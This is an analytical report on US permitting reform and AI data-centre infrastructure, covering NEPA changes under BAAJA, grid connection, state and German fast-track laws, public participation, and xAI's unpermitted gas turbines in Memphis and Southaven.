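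On 21 April 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts, Denise Casper, blocked all five actions because they were probably unlawful. She accepted testimony that 57.2 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity had been cancelled or put at serious risk of delay. If those plants ran at an average of 25% of capacity, as Wright assumes for solar, they would produce as much energy as 14 gigawatts running constantly. That is close to the low end of the 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas that the IEA expects data centres to have by 2030. However, the estimate of lost and delayed capacity came from the plaintiffs' expert, and some of the projects at risk may still go ahead.

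The ruling protects only the plaintiffs and their members, and the government has appealed. Courts have also let five offshore wind projects continue after the Interior Department suspended their leases. Some delays began before Trump took office in January 2025. Gerard cites Jackalope Wind, whose review has been stuck since March 2024.

The administration's engineering argument is that data centres need power on demand. Capacity density does not measure whether a plant can provide it, since a dense plant can be unreliable and a sprawling solar farm with batteries can deliver power in the evening. Keeping developers out of a species database has nothing to do with reliability. These actions are the best evidence so far for critics who call the race a pretext, because officials slowed power plants while declaring a power shortage.

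### Connecting to the grid

Renewable plants and storage made up 85% of the capacity waiting for grid connections at the end of 2025, according to *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*, a forecast by the research firm Rhodium Group (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026).

Texas gets power plants through the grid connection process faster than other states by requiring less of them beforehand. In most of the country, the developer usually has to pay for upgrades to the wider network before the plant can connect fully. If one developer drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for the others. The main Texas grid operator mostly studies the equipment needed to connect the plant safely. If lines later become overloaded, it orders some plants to produce less. The industry calls this approach "connect and manage".

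Connect and manage probably explains much of the gap between the short waits in Texas and the much longer ones in California and New York, but Texas also has cheap open land and a main grid that lies within one state and largely outside federal regulation. Developers lose some sales in exchange for the speed. In 2022 the grid operator turned away about 5% of available wind power and 9% of available solar. Customers also pay for new lines, because Texas spreads the cost across everyone's bills.

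This approach leaves environmental permits unchanged, so it is one of the few ways to save years without cutting public review. However, it shifts some risk from the developer to the customer.

FERC changed its rules for connecting power plants to the grid in 2023. Grid operators under its authority now study projects in groups, favour those that have secured their land, and can face penalties for late studies. Queues shortened in the first half of 2026, but developers were also withdrawing speculative projects, and the figures do not show how much each change contributed.

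In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to write a federal rule by the end of April 2026 for connecting data centres and other customers that draw more than 20 megawatts. The proposal included 60-day studies for data centres that agree to cut their demand when the grid is short of power. In December 2025 FERC told PJM, the grid operator for northern Virginia and much of the region around it, to write clearer terms for data centres that take power from a plant next door. Large sites take years to build and connect, so these measures are too new to have produced finished projects whose waiting times could be compared.

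A flexible connection resembles the Texas approach. The customer gets power sooner and accepts interruptions, and engineers don't have to plan new lines for the few hours a year when demand peaks. It is unclear how many AI developers will accept interruptions. A company that has spent $30 billion on computing hardware loses a lot when the machines sit idle, though batteries or on-site generators could cover short gaps.

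### New York and California

New York set up a state siting office for large wind and solar farms in 2020. The office applies standard permit conditions and must decide within a year of receiving a complete application. If it doesn't, the developer gets the permit automatically. The office can also set aside local laws it considers unreasonably burdensome, so towns lost a power they had often used to block wind farms.

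The earlier state process commonly took several years, so a one-year limit is a big change. But the year starts only when the office accepts the application as complete, and developers may need a long time to reach that point. A faster siting permit also doesn't shorten New York's slow grid queue.

Since 2022, developers of large solar, wind and storage projects in California have been able to apply to the state's energy commission instead of the county, and the commission aims to decide within 270 days of a complete application. It still writes a full environmental report and takes public comment, but counties lose their veto. In June 2025 it approved the first project under this process, Darden, a solar farm of about 1,150 megawatts with batteries in Fresno County.

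Later that month California exempted many urban housing projects and some factories from its environmental review law, so they no longer need the study at all. Too few projects have been finished under either approach for a before-and-after comparison, and the state's queue for grid connections would delay many of them anyway. Legislators have also proposed changing land use approvals for data centres, according to Pratt's Energy Law Report.

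### Germany's emergency laws

Germany is the closest comparison for speeding up approvals in a declared emergency. It depended heavily on Russian gas when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and it had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship. Within days of the invasion, Chancellor Olaf Scholz promised two terminals. A law that took effect in June let authorities skip the environmental impact assessment for some floating terminals, cut the time for public objections to about two weeks, and sent lawsuits directly to the Federal Administrative Court, the country's highest court for such cases.

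The first terminal, at Wilhelmshaven on the North Sea, opened on 17 December 2022, less than ten months after Scholz's announcement. Projects of this kind normally take years, and earlier plans for Wilhelmshaven were never carried out. The legal changes almost certainly helped, since an ordinary assessment alone could have taken longer than the whole project did.

Other advantages helped. The terminal was a ship the government had chartered, so nobody had to build storage tanks or a processing plant on land. The state took on much of the financial risk, and the site already had a jetty. Because equipment and money were already available, a delay in permits would have delayed the project. An American data centre developer still waiting for a turbine would gain much less from a law like Germany's.

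The law also stayed in force after the emergency had eased. In 2023, liquefied gas arriving at German terminals made up only about 7% of the country's gas imports, but the government still used the law to push through another terminal at Mukran, on the holiday island of Rügen, over strong local opposition. Supporters regard the spare capacity as insurance, while environmental groups argued that the country was building more than it needed.

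Germany kept most of its permit system for wind power but changed how officials weigh competing interests. A 2022 law declared renewable energy to be in the "overriding public interest", so officials weighing a turbine against the view of a historic church, for example, should normally favour the turbine. Another law requires the states to set aside 2% of the country's land for wind by 2032. In 2023 the government also dropped project-by-project impact assessments and most wildlife surveys inside designated wind zones. Developers had to use existing data to reduce harm to wildlife, or pay into a species protection fund.

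Approvals of onshore wind rose from about 4 gigawatts in 2022 to about 14 in 2024. New onshore capacity lagged, rising only from 2.4 gigawatts in 2022 to 3.3 in 2024, because a developer with a permit still needs an auction contract, equipment and a grid connection. The permitting laws were only part of the reason approvals rose. At the start of 2023 the regulator also raised the maximum price in wind auctions by 25%, which made more projects worth proposing.

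King and colleagues cite German power lines as proof that reform can make a difference, because the federal regulator approved 45% more kilometres of high-voltage line in 2025 than in 2024. A single year's rise is weak evidence. Long lines take years to plan, so planning for many of those approved in 2025 must have begun before the latest reforms.

### Which reforms removed checks

| Reform | Evidence on speed | Check removed |
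|---|---|---|
| 2023 deadlines and page limits | Shorter documents, effect on time unproven | None directly, though agencies may study less |
| FAST-41 | No clear gain | Four years of the time to sue |
| Tiered reviews | Faster project studies, time for the broad study not counted | None if the broad study is recent |
| Lighter office workload | About three to five months for solar projects | None |
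| Interior's emergency procedures | Reviews take weeks, no evidence of earlier construction | Most of the time for study and comment |
| Connect and manage in Texas | Less than half the queue time of California or New York | None in environmental law |
| New York's siting office | One-year limit, no matched comparison | Some local control |
| German gas terminals | Under ten months for the first | Impact assessment, most objection time, lower courts |
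| German wind laws | Approved capacity more than tripled | Most wildlife surveys in wind zones |

Texas and the Corps offices are the strongest evidence that a government can save time without cutting public review, and neither involves NEPA reform. Germany's gas terminals are the strongest evidence that removing checks saves time, but only for a project with no other source of delay. Interior's procedures cut checks about as much as Germany's did but have not yet produced a comparable result.

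### What forecasters expect from BAAJA

BAAJA is too new to have results, and every figure for its effects is a forecast. King and colleagues modelled the bill as its sponsors introduced it in September 2026, before the November changes. They covered power lines, gas pipelines and the rules on who pays for data centres' grid costs. For 2040, compared with no new law, they project:

- household electricity bills $50–78 a year lower;
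- 17–249 gigawatts more clean power, built over the years to 2040;
- exports of liquefied natural gas 8–15% higher;
- greenhouse gas emissions 5–148 million tonnes a year lower.

The highest estimate for clean power is almost fifteen times the lowest, so the result depends heavily on assumptions about gas prices, technology costs and how many lines companies build. In the model, BAAJA nearly triples the recent pace of building lines between regions. That is plausible because recent building was so slow. The years 2021–2024 were the four slowest for high-voltage lines since at least 2010. But companies still need customers, state approvals and transformers. Part of the saving on household bills comes from the ban on charging other customers for data centres' costs, and that ban would lower bills even if no project moved faster.

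The administration's forecast of $1.5 trillion in new investment means little without an estimate of what companies would have invested anyway. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the cost of laws, has been building a tool to help answer such questions. *A Model for Estimating the Economic Effects of Changes in Permitting Requirements* (Swanson, 2026) treats both the length of the wait and the chance of approval as uncertain. This makes it useful for assessing BAAJA, since limits on lawsuits may encourage investment by reducing the risk of a very long delay, even if the typical wait hardly changes.

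Solid evidence on the effects of these reforms will take time. The limits on lawsuits already apply, so changes in court cases could show up within a year or two. Agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, and an impact statement that begins then and takes the full two years will not be finished until mid-2029.

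## What the public loses when review is cut

The public has already lost some of its power over projects, though it is still uncertain how much time these reforms will save. *Price Of Speed*, a comment in the Environmental Law Reporter, describes 2025 as the start of the most consequential cutback in NEPA's 55-year history. It accepts that many reformers wanted faster housing, public transport and clean energy in good faith, but argues that the Trump administration has used their momentum to erode safeguards without assuring the public any material benefit.

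How much the public loses when review is cut depends on what the safeguards achieved. Researchers have rarely compared similar projects with and without a review, so much of the evidence comes from single cases, and advocates choose cases that support their side.

### Data centres and the projects that serve them

Data centres on private land rarely had to undergo federal review. Adelman and colleagues note that state and local laws often matter most there, while federal laws control federal land. The federal changes therefore affect data centre buildings less than the pipelines, power lines and wetland permits they depend on.

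| Part of the project | What the public could do in 2024 | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Server halls on private land | Speak at a county hearing, sue under state law | No federal change |
| Data centre on federal land | Comment on a federal review, sue in federal court | A flaw in the NEPA study no longer cancels the approval |
| On-site gas plant | Comment on an air permit, usually from the state | The EPA has proposed letting some building work start before the permit |
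| Filling a wetland | Comment on an individual permit | General permits, which need no individual notice, last ten years instead of five |
| Interstate pipeline, or power line across federal land | Comment, propose other routes, sue | Only commenters can sue over NEPA, and the approval survives if they win |

Opponents of BAAJA sometimes don't distinguish between projects that need federal approval and those that states permit. Friends of the Earth's *Resources Opposing Senate Permitting Reform Bill BAAJA* (2026), a collection of opponents' material, warns that the law will lock in fossil fuel projects to support gas plants for the AI boom. The warning applies to interstate pipelines, which need federal approval. It applies less well to the gas plants, because most of them get their permits from a state and never had a NEPA review.

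### Telling people what is planned

An agency that studies a project has to publish what it may approve and what harm it expects. BAAJA keeps this duty. The Senate substitute defines NEPA as a procedure by which agencies "shall consider and inform the public" about foreseeable environmental effects. The substitute's table of contents also lists public announcements by the Energy Department about certain nuclear facilities. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill as introduced required agencies to follow common data and technology standards, which could make documents easier to find.

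An agency has to tell the public much less when it does no environmental study, and each new categorical exclusion exempts another class of actions from study. The detention centre in Florida's Big Cypress preserve is an extreme case, because neighbours had no study to read before paving began.

The EPA may also say less about who is harmed. Its proposed NEPA rules remove references to specific populations, and the agency says it considers the effects on all individuals, according to E&E News' *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*. FERC made a similar change to its own rules a week earlier. An agency could still report that a compressor station would mostly affect one poor neighbourhood, but its rules would no longer prompt it to check for this.

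Supporters of shorter reviews can fairly reply that hardly anyone except lawyers reads an impact statement of several hundred pages, and that a shorter one might tell residents more.

### Taking comments

Public comments are useful because the agency has to answer them. It can deal quickly with a comment that only states opposition, but one that shows an error in an emissions estimate may force it to redo the work.

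Project Jupiter in New Mexico is the clearest example of an AI project changing during review, though the dispute over its gas plants concerned a state air permit, not NEPA. Oracle replaced the planned gas plants with much cleaner fuel cells after regulators received thousands of comments. The comments may not have been decisive, because the regulators had also challenged the company's emissions estimates. Concerns raised in federal reviews also led developers to shrink at least four of the solar projects that Resources for the Future studied.

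BAAJA gives the public a statutory right to comment and allows only those who have commented to sue. Bookbinder points out that long reviews gave environmental groups time to organise and to explain a project to the public, and that shorter reviews will leave less time for this. Where a state review replaces the federal one, the state's comment rules may apply, and these could be weaker.

Critics say that organised groups dominate the process. *Congress backs divisive reform to foundational environmental laws* (Brown, 2026) reports that Representative Bruce Westerman, the Republican chair of the House Natural Resources Committee, told the House that such groups "profit by dragging out the process". The busiest groups' record in court does not suggest they file weak cases. Liscow's objection that rich communities use NEPA best is harder to answer.

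BAAJA's commenting rule probably makes that imbalance worse. If well-funded groups respond by objecting to everything, agencies will also have more objections to answer, which could lengthen the studies that Congress wanted to shorten.

### Comparing alternatives

NEPA requires an agency to consider other ways to meet the same need, as well as doing nothing. In the early 1990s the Energy Department was choosing a reactor to make tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons. Energy Secretary James Watkins told Congress in 1992 that the environmental study had helped him resist pressure to pick a technology that would have been wrong for the country. The department postponed the choice and never built the reactor.

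Few reviews have such a dramatic result, and for private projects, comparing alternatives is often a formality. A developer applies to build a specific project on land it already controls. The agency lists several alternatives, finds that they do not meet the developer's aims, and approves what the developer asked for. It usually cannot make the developer buy different land.

A pipeline or power line can usually take more than one route. FERC demanded a study of other routes for Project Jupiter's pipeline, and the Forest Service could do the same for a line through a forest. But after *Seven County* and BAAJA, objectors have little chance of stopping a line on the grounds that the agency ignored a better route.

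Defenders of NEPA also argue that comparing options early saves time later. Adelman and colleagues cite a 2019 study of more than 600 rules that designate habitat for endangered species. Agencies finished rules with a NEPA review an average of 93 days sooner than rules without one. Regional differences may explain part of that gap, because federal appeals courts disagree on whether these rules need a NEPA review. Habitat rules are also very different from power lines. The article's other evidence is a highway study, which found that spending more on planning and design cuts construction time and cost. That is sensible advice about planning, but the quoted passage does not deal with environmental review.

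### Adding up effects across projects

Oil and gas wells provide the best evidence that fuller review reduces harm. In 2005 Congress exempted some wells on federal land from individual study. Adelman and colleagues report that Mark Capone and John Ruple found in 2017 that these wells did significantly more environmental damage than wells that had gone through more rigorous analysis. This was partly because officials approved wells piecemeal, which led companies to build well pads and roads inefficiently.

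Unlike most evidence on NEPA, their study compares similar projects with and without a fuller review. One weakness is that the two groups of wells may have been on different kinds of land, because Congress limited several of the exclusions to places where companies had already drilled or where an earlier study had foreseen drilling.

An agency that approves pipelines to a cluster of data centres one at a time could miss their combined effects. The council's withdrawn regulations required agencies to count a project's effects together with those of other past, present and likely future projects. Under *Seven County*, agencies may leave separate projects out of a review.

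Some exclusions pose little risk of this kind. *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, calls new exclusions for rewiring existing power lines and upgrading existing gas pipelines appropriate. New wires on old towers disturb much less land than new well pads and roads, so the finding about oil wells is weak evidence against them.

Usually nobody adds up the effects of multiple data centres. Counties vote on rezonings and state agencies issue air permits one at a time. Biden's plan for a broad study ended when Trump revoked the order behind it. BAAJA will collect data on large sites' electricity use, which will help grid planners but not a county that needs to know how much water ten campuses would draw from the same river.

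### Consulting tribes and protecting historic places

Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act requires agencies to consult tribes about places that matter to them. An agency's own survey may miss a burial ground or ceremonial site that tribal members know about. Early consultation lets the developer move the project while moving it is still cheap.

The Quechan Tribe forced the Imperial Valley solar project off federal land after a judge found that the Interior Department had probably failed to consult the tribe properly.

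*How the Permitting Bill Threatens our Historic and Cultural Sites* (Lord 2026) cites the African Burial Ground in New York as proof that historic places and new buildings can coexist. In 1991 archaeologists working ahead of a federal office tower in Manhattan found intact graves of enslaved and free Africans, and eventually uncovered more than 400. The government dropped part of the building, and the site is now a national monument. Public protest and pressure from Congress did at least as much to save the site as the National Historic Preservation Act, since the government had already begun construction.

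Lord, a lawyer who runs Earthjustice's work with tribes, describes two threats to consultation:

- In July 2026 the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation, which oversees the act, put forward draft rules that Lord says would make tribal consultation and public participation largely optional. They would also limit which culturally important places agencies can protect.
- The original version of BAAJA would have let agencies skip consultation until they had written a report on the project and its likely effects. Under that version, an agency that found no harmful effect would never have had to consult at all.

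Lord wrote five days before the sponsors dropped most of their changes to the procedure, so the second complaint may no longer apply, but the first still does. Lord acknowledges that a court or a later administration could undo the council's rules.

The signed law still lets agencies override objections from tribal and state preservation officers, and courts will presume that they cannot review an override. Bookbinder reports that the original bill also required plaintiffs suing under laws other than NEPA to show a "substantial likelihood" of winning, rather than a likelihood, before a judge could halt work early. If that wording survived, the Quechan Tribe would have had a harder case to make. BAAJA's ban on injunctions for NEPA violations would not have stopped the tribe, because the tribe's strongest claim was about consultation.

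The National Congress of American Indians, the main national body representing tribal governments, asked Congress to reject the original bill's changes to historic preservation, as did the Native American Rights Fund and many individual tribes. Opposition continued after the November changes. Pueblo and tribal leaders watched the House vote from the gallery, and Brown reports that Representative Teresa Leger Fernández of New Mexico called the bill a "deal with the devil". CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) describes a contest between unions and the clean energy industry on one side and environmental and tribal groups on the other.

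The Institute for Progress argues that Section 106 can be long and burdensome, and says BAAJA writes a duty to consult into law while leaving the decision to agencies. But tribes had leverage because a court could stop a project if officials had not listened properly, and the duty to consult is weaker if courts can't do that. Critics of the law tend not to mention that the Senate substitute includes money for tribal preservation offices, whose staff have to answer every agency that consults them.

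None of this protects a burial site beneath server halls on private land if the project needs no federal permit. The tribe would have to rely on state law.

### Letting a court check the agency

Under BAAJA, judges probably could not halt projects over NEPA violations, as Sankar (2026) explains in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*. Some supporters argued before the vote that judges still could, because the bill left the Administrative Procedure Act alone and plaintiffs sue under that act. But NEPA gives nobody a right to sue, so every suit to enforce it already goes through the Administrative Procedure Act. A limit on NEPA remedies must apply to those suits to have any effect.

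Sankar litigated NEPA cases for the Justice Department and now works for Earthjustice, which opposed the bill. But the clause he quotes makes remand "the only remedy the court may order", and it is hard to see how a judge could order anything else.

Agencies win most cases, so some people think this is a small loss. Courts still ordered corrections in about a quarter of the rulings in the Breakthrough Institute's larger dataset, though Bookbinder concedes that agencies usually reach the same decision after correcting a study.

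BAAJA removes most of the threat of a lawsuit, and that threat may matter more than the ruling if corrected studies seldom change decisions. Agency lawyers check whether a draft study would survive in court, and staff fix the weak parts before anyone sues. Nobody has measured how many projects improved this way, and reformers object that the same caution makes the studies longer.

Even under the old law, courts could do little about a finished project, as the Dakota Access and James River cases showed. The new rule matters most for unbuilt projects, where cancelling a permit used to give an agency time to reconsider before the damage was done.

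### Letting a later government correct a permit

A government sometimes concludes that its predecessor approved a project on bad evidence. In 2020 the first Trump administration approved a 211-mile road to copper deposits in Alaska's Ambler district. The Biden administration found that the study behind that approval had dealt poorly with tribal consultation and the effects on subsistence hunting and fishing. It did a new study and refused the road in 2024. Trump reversed the refusal in October 2025.

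Opponents of BAAJA can cite the Ambler road as a faulty approval that a new government corrected, while supporters can argue that no company can plan around three different decisions on a project in about five years. Supporters have a stronger example in the administration's orders stopping offshore wind farms that already had permits.

Section 1401 would make it much harder for a later administration to do what Biden's officials did, unless courts read the exceptions as broadly as Arnold & Porter's lawyers do. Earthjustice says several of the bill's amendments would also freeze federal analysis, so officials could not respond to new science or technology.

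Locking in approvals matters for AI infrastructure because the industry changes quickly. A pipeline approved in 2027 to supply a gas-powered data centre could run for decades, while the centre's owner may replace the servers, and perhaps the power source, within a few years. If the demand disappears or the spill analysis proves wrong, a future agency will have fewer ways to respond.

### What residents learn late

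The most serious complaints about secrecy concern local approvals, which BAAJA does not affect. In Boyce, Louisiana, several local and state officials negotiated with a technology company under non-disclosure agreements. The project took residents by surprise, and some objected, including Shannon McManus, a former sheriff's deputy. By July 2026 the site was under construction. Hawkins (2026) reports in *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* that developers use these agreements around the country and that lawmakers have begun to take notice.

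Residents of Tucson, Arizona, changed a data centre project known as Project Blue, but only after the county had agreed to sell land for it. County officials had signed a non-disclosure agreement for the project, and the county's supervisors agreed to the sale in June 2025. Reporters then found a county memo that named Amazon's cloud business as the company behind it. Residents of the desert city most wanted to know how much water the site would use. In August, after crowded public meetings, the city council voted unanimously against annexing the land, a step the project needed to get city water. The developer carried on outside the city and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water.

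Developers say confidentiality helps them avoid "running afoul of insider trading rules", according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*. A listed company's plan to spend billions of dollars could move its share price, so officials who know about it early need to keep quiet. Landowners also ask for higher prices once they know which company is buying. These are reasons to hide a company's name for some months, but weak reasons to hide how much power and water a site would use or to keep confidentiality agreements in force until shortly before a vote.

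Reforms to federal review may make this secrecy more effective, though they did not cause it. Applications for wetland permits and pipelines are public, and they can be the first sign of a large project. If a general permit replaces an individual one, or an exclusion replaces a study, residents lose an early warning that a developer could not keep secret.

### Site approval as a say over AI

Some people who speak at a rezoning hearing are more concerned about AI itself than about noise or water. They may fear for their jobs, or think companies are building systems nobody can control. A hearing is one of the few places where ordinary residents can raise these concerns with officials who have to vote.

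The case for using site approval this way is that it gives the public leverage. An AI company can decide what to train without a public hearing, but a gigawatt campus needs land and power, which usually require somebody's consent. Biden's order used that leverage by making cooperation with government testing of AI models a condition of leasing federal land. Because the government was acting as a landlord, it did not have to claim that testing models was part of an environmental review.

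Environmental law would not support such a condition. In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously held that NEPA did not require regulators to study neighbours' fear of another accident before allowing a reactor at Three Mile Island to restart. The court reasoned that an effect must have a close causal link to a change in the physical environment. A worker's fear of losing a job to software would almost certainly fail that test.

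Zoning law is not much better suited to the purpose. A board that refused a site because its members disliked AI would invite a lawsuit, since zoning decisions generally have to rest on the use of land. Members could cite traffic instead, but they would then be using traffic as a pretext, as critics accuse the Trump administration of using the race. A county also has no practical way to control what the servers do. The same building might process hospital records one year and train a new model the next. One county's refusal may only move the project, perhaps to a poorer county that needs the tax revenue more.

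Many refusals together could slow the industry, and nuclear power offers a precedent. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because the state had justified it on economic grounds rather than radiation safety, which was a federal matter. No company has started building a commercial reactor in California since. Opponents of nuclear power used a state siting law to get a result they could not get from the federal government. People still dispute whether that served the public, because gas plants generated much of the electricity that reactors might have supplied.

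## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, powered two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines that it started running before it had air permits. Its timetable can be compared with the one it would have followed if it had waited.

### Memphis

xAI built its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in 122 days, according to *Musk Mucking Up Memphis*, a law journal article. It began operating in June 2024. The company needed more power than the grid could quickly supply, so it brought in as many as 35 gas turbines.

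In August a Memphis coalition (2024) complained to the Shelby County Health Department, which issues the city's air permits, that the turbines had none. County officials said an exemption let them run for up to 364 days. The coalition thought xAI was relying on a federal exemption for "nonroad engines", which include portable generators. Fortune (2025) reported that Patrick Anderson of the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, said in June 2025 that the exemption did not cover turbines, and that more than 364 days had passed anyway.

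xAI applied for a permit about six months after the turbines started, and none of them had equipment to limit smog-forming pollution, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. On 2 July 2025 the department approved 15 permanent turbines. It also told the law center in writing that temporary turbines of any size counted as nonroad engines and needed no exemption, according to *Primary documents*, an unsigned online compilation of records.

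The NAACP and a local group appealed against the permit. In December the county's air board upheld it by six votes to one. xAI had removed the temporary turbines by then, which counted in its favour. According to the Tri-State Defender, xAI's lawyer said the law on temporary turbines was "clear as mud", and the county's lawyer said the EPA had told the department that the temporary ones needed no permit. The law center complained that the board had not considered the law on its merits.

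### Southaven

In July 2025 an xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought land in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line from Memphis, for a plant to power a second data centre, Colossus 2. On 25 July xAI told the state's environmental regulator about its plans. The regulator replied four days later that turbines on trailers were "mobile sources", exempt from air permits, if each stayed no more than 12 months. The first three turbines arrived on 1 August.

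The counts below come from an inventory attached to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a settlement between the state and MZX Tech. The last count subtracts the 11 turbines that xAI had removed by the end of August, according to *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* (Hardiman, 2026).

| Date | Temporary turbines | Event |
|---|---|---|
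| 1 August 2025 | 3 | First turbines arrive |
| 10 March 2026 | 27 | State board approves 41 permanent turbines |
| 14 April 2026 | 37 | NAACP sues over the first 27 |
| 15 July 2026 | 69 | Last turbines arrive |
| 31 August 2026 | 58 | xAI has removed 11 |

Together the 69 turbines could produce about 1,700 megawatts, more than the 1,200 planned for the permanent plant. xAI did not notify the state before adding them. The regulator said in May that the company didn't have to, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026). When asked whether there was any limit on the number of turbines, the regulator said it was "evaluating the situation".

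Of the 69 turbines, 42 arrived after the board had approved the permanent plant, when xAI was no longer waiting for that plant's permit. The state's order cites "supply chain challenges" as the reason some of the permanent turbines were delayed.

The order lets 13 of the temporary turbines run past their 12-month limit, until the end of 2026. The last of the 69 must stop by 14 July 2027. After the August removals, the schedule required no more turbines to stop until 17 December, so as many as 58 could still have been running in early December 2026.

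### What a permit would have required

A gas plant this large needs the stricter Clean Air Act permit for major sources, which requires the best available pollution controls and public comment. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), the company must also show through computer modelling that the plant will not push local air pollution past national limits, and must meet its emission limits for as long as the plant runs. Mississippi also requires emission offsets where air pollution already exceeds a national limit.

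Selective catalytic reduction (SCR), a leading pollution control for gas turbines, uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, into nitrogen and water. Injecting water to cool the flame is simpler but generally reduces nitrogen oxides less.

| Requirement in Southaven | 69 temporary turbines | 41 permanent turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set by an air permit | None | Yes, from March 2026 |
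| Controls | SCR on 14, water injection on 55 | Best available technology |
| Modelling before approval | Not required | Required |
| Public comment | None | 16 January to 17 February 2026 |
| Offsets | None | None, though the NAACP says state rules require them |

The 14 turbines with SCR supplied only about 11% of the temporary plant's capacity. The regulator had asked xAI to use available controls, and the July order required xAI to keep them running. But nobody outside xAI and the regulator had a say in which controls were good enough.

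Residents could comment on the permanent plant, but 27 temporary turbines were already on site. More than 200 people came to the February hearing, and nobody spoke in favour, according to a protest letter from the NAACP (2026). The board met the next month on an election day, almost three hours' drive away, and approved the plant unanimously, so the comments may have had little effect.

In Memphis the permit came a year late and covered only the 15 permanent turbines. The appeal compared it with a permit for similar turbines at a plant run by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's public power company. According to *Primary documents*, the TVA permit required continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides and specified the control technology. The county's lawyer told the air board that the monitoring and control requirements for xAI were stringent.

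### How much the turbines pollute

The NAACP estimates that the first 27 Southaven turbines, which total 495 megawatts, could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The permanent plant could emit just over 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants a year, according to figures from xAI's application cited in Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. Per megawatt, that is about a third of the NAACP's figure for the temporary turbines. The comparison is rough because one estimate comes from the plaintiffs and the other from the company, but it suggests that the permit's limits reduce emissions substantially.

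Satellite data suggest that the NAACP's estimate may be low. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) compared average pollution over the area before and after the turbines arrived, allowing for wind direction. It calculated that turbines without SCR emitted about 0.93 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, plus or minus 0.18. At that rate, the 13 turbines without SCR in the lawsuit, which can produce 313 megawatts, would emit about 2,800 tons a year if they ran nonstop at full capacity. Real emissions would be lower if some turbines stood idle. A November paper, *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026), also reports a pollution hotspot that crossed a state line.

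Studies of the smaller Memphis plant found weaker effects. Computer modelling published in March 2025, based on the company's reported emissions, found that the turbines would raise fine-particle levels in two nearby neighbourhoods by about 1%. Nitrogen dioxide, sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide would stay well below national limits, but fine particles were already above theirs.

At TIME's request, University of Tennessee researchers compared satellite data from before and after June 2024. Average nitrogen dioxide levels in the area had risen by 3%, but peak levels immediately around the data centre had risen by 79%.

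Both Memphis results can be right, because a plume can raise pollution sharply near the stacks, or when the wind blows a certain way, without raising the average much. The modelling also depends on the company's figures being accurate. Neither result is much evidence about smog, because nitrogen oxides take time to form ozone and the wind can carry them a long way first. According to the NAACP, ozone in Memphis and in the county around Southaven already exceeds the federal standard.

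The pollution would have been harmful even with a permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) cites modelling that estimates the health damage from the permanent turbines at tens of millions of dollars.

### The lawsuit and the company's defence

The NAACP, represented by the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice, sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court in April 2026. It wants the court to shut down the turbines until they have permits and to impose penalties.

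xAI's best defence is that it asked first. The state told the company in writing that it needed no permit, and the July order says the turbines did not break Mississippi's permitting rules. xAI also argued that Congress could not constitutionally let private groups enforce the Clean Air Act. On its website the company says it is removing the mobile turbines rapidly and spending millions of dollars on sound walls and quieter equipment. Residents had complained of a constant hum, and some filed a separate lawsuit over the noise in June.

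In Memphis the Greater Memphis Chamber defended the 15 permanent turbines as emergency backup and credited the city's "business-friendly regulatory environment" for the permit.

According to the Mississippi Free Press (2026), the Justice Department asked the court in June 2026 to dismiss the case against xAI and called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security", citing a Defense Department official and recent military operations against Iran. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reports that xAI told an appeals court in October that the American military relied on Grok for targeting in a current conflict.

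People who invoke the AI race usually ask for quicker permits, but here the government went further and wanted to stop a private group from enforcing the permit requirement at all. Six of the first seven smaller turbines had SCR by 6 September 2025, five weeks after the first arrived. This weakens the government's case because it suggests xAI did not have to choose between uncontrolled turbines and no power, though fitting SCR to the larger machines may be harder.

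On 19 October, the district court refused the government's request to end the case. The Justice Department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit, according to Moltzen (2026), *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the suit, ruling that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that private groups could enforce the Act (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but said the court was not bound by that view. The state's advice could still matter if she sets a penalty.

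The permanent plant has fared better. The NAACP and other groups appealed its permit, partly over the missing offsets. Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* that the state board upheld the permit after a two-day hearing in November. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had bought xAI in February.

### How much time xAI gained

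xAI gained about half a year in Memphis by starting its turbines before it had a permit. The county took roughly six months to decide on the permit, so if xAI had applied when the turbines started and waited for a decision, it would have waited until about the end of 2024. TVA approved 150 megawatts of grid power for the site in November 2024, about five months after the turbines started, and the connection would have taken longer.

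In Southaven, the state took about seven months to approve the permanent plant. If xAI had needed a permit for its temporary turbines and the state had taken as long, the first turbine would have started in March 2026 instead of August 2025.

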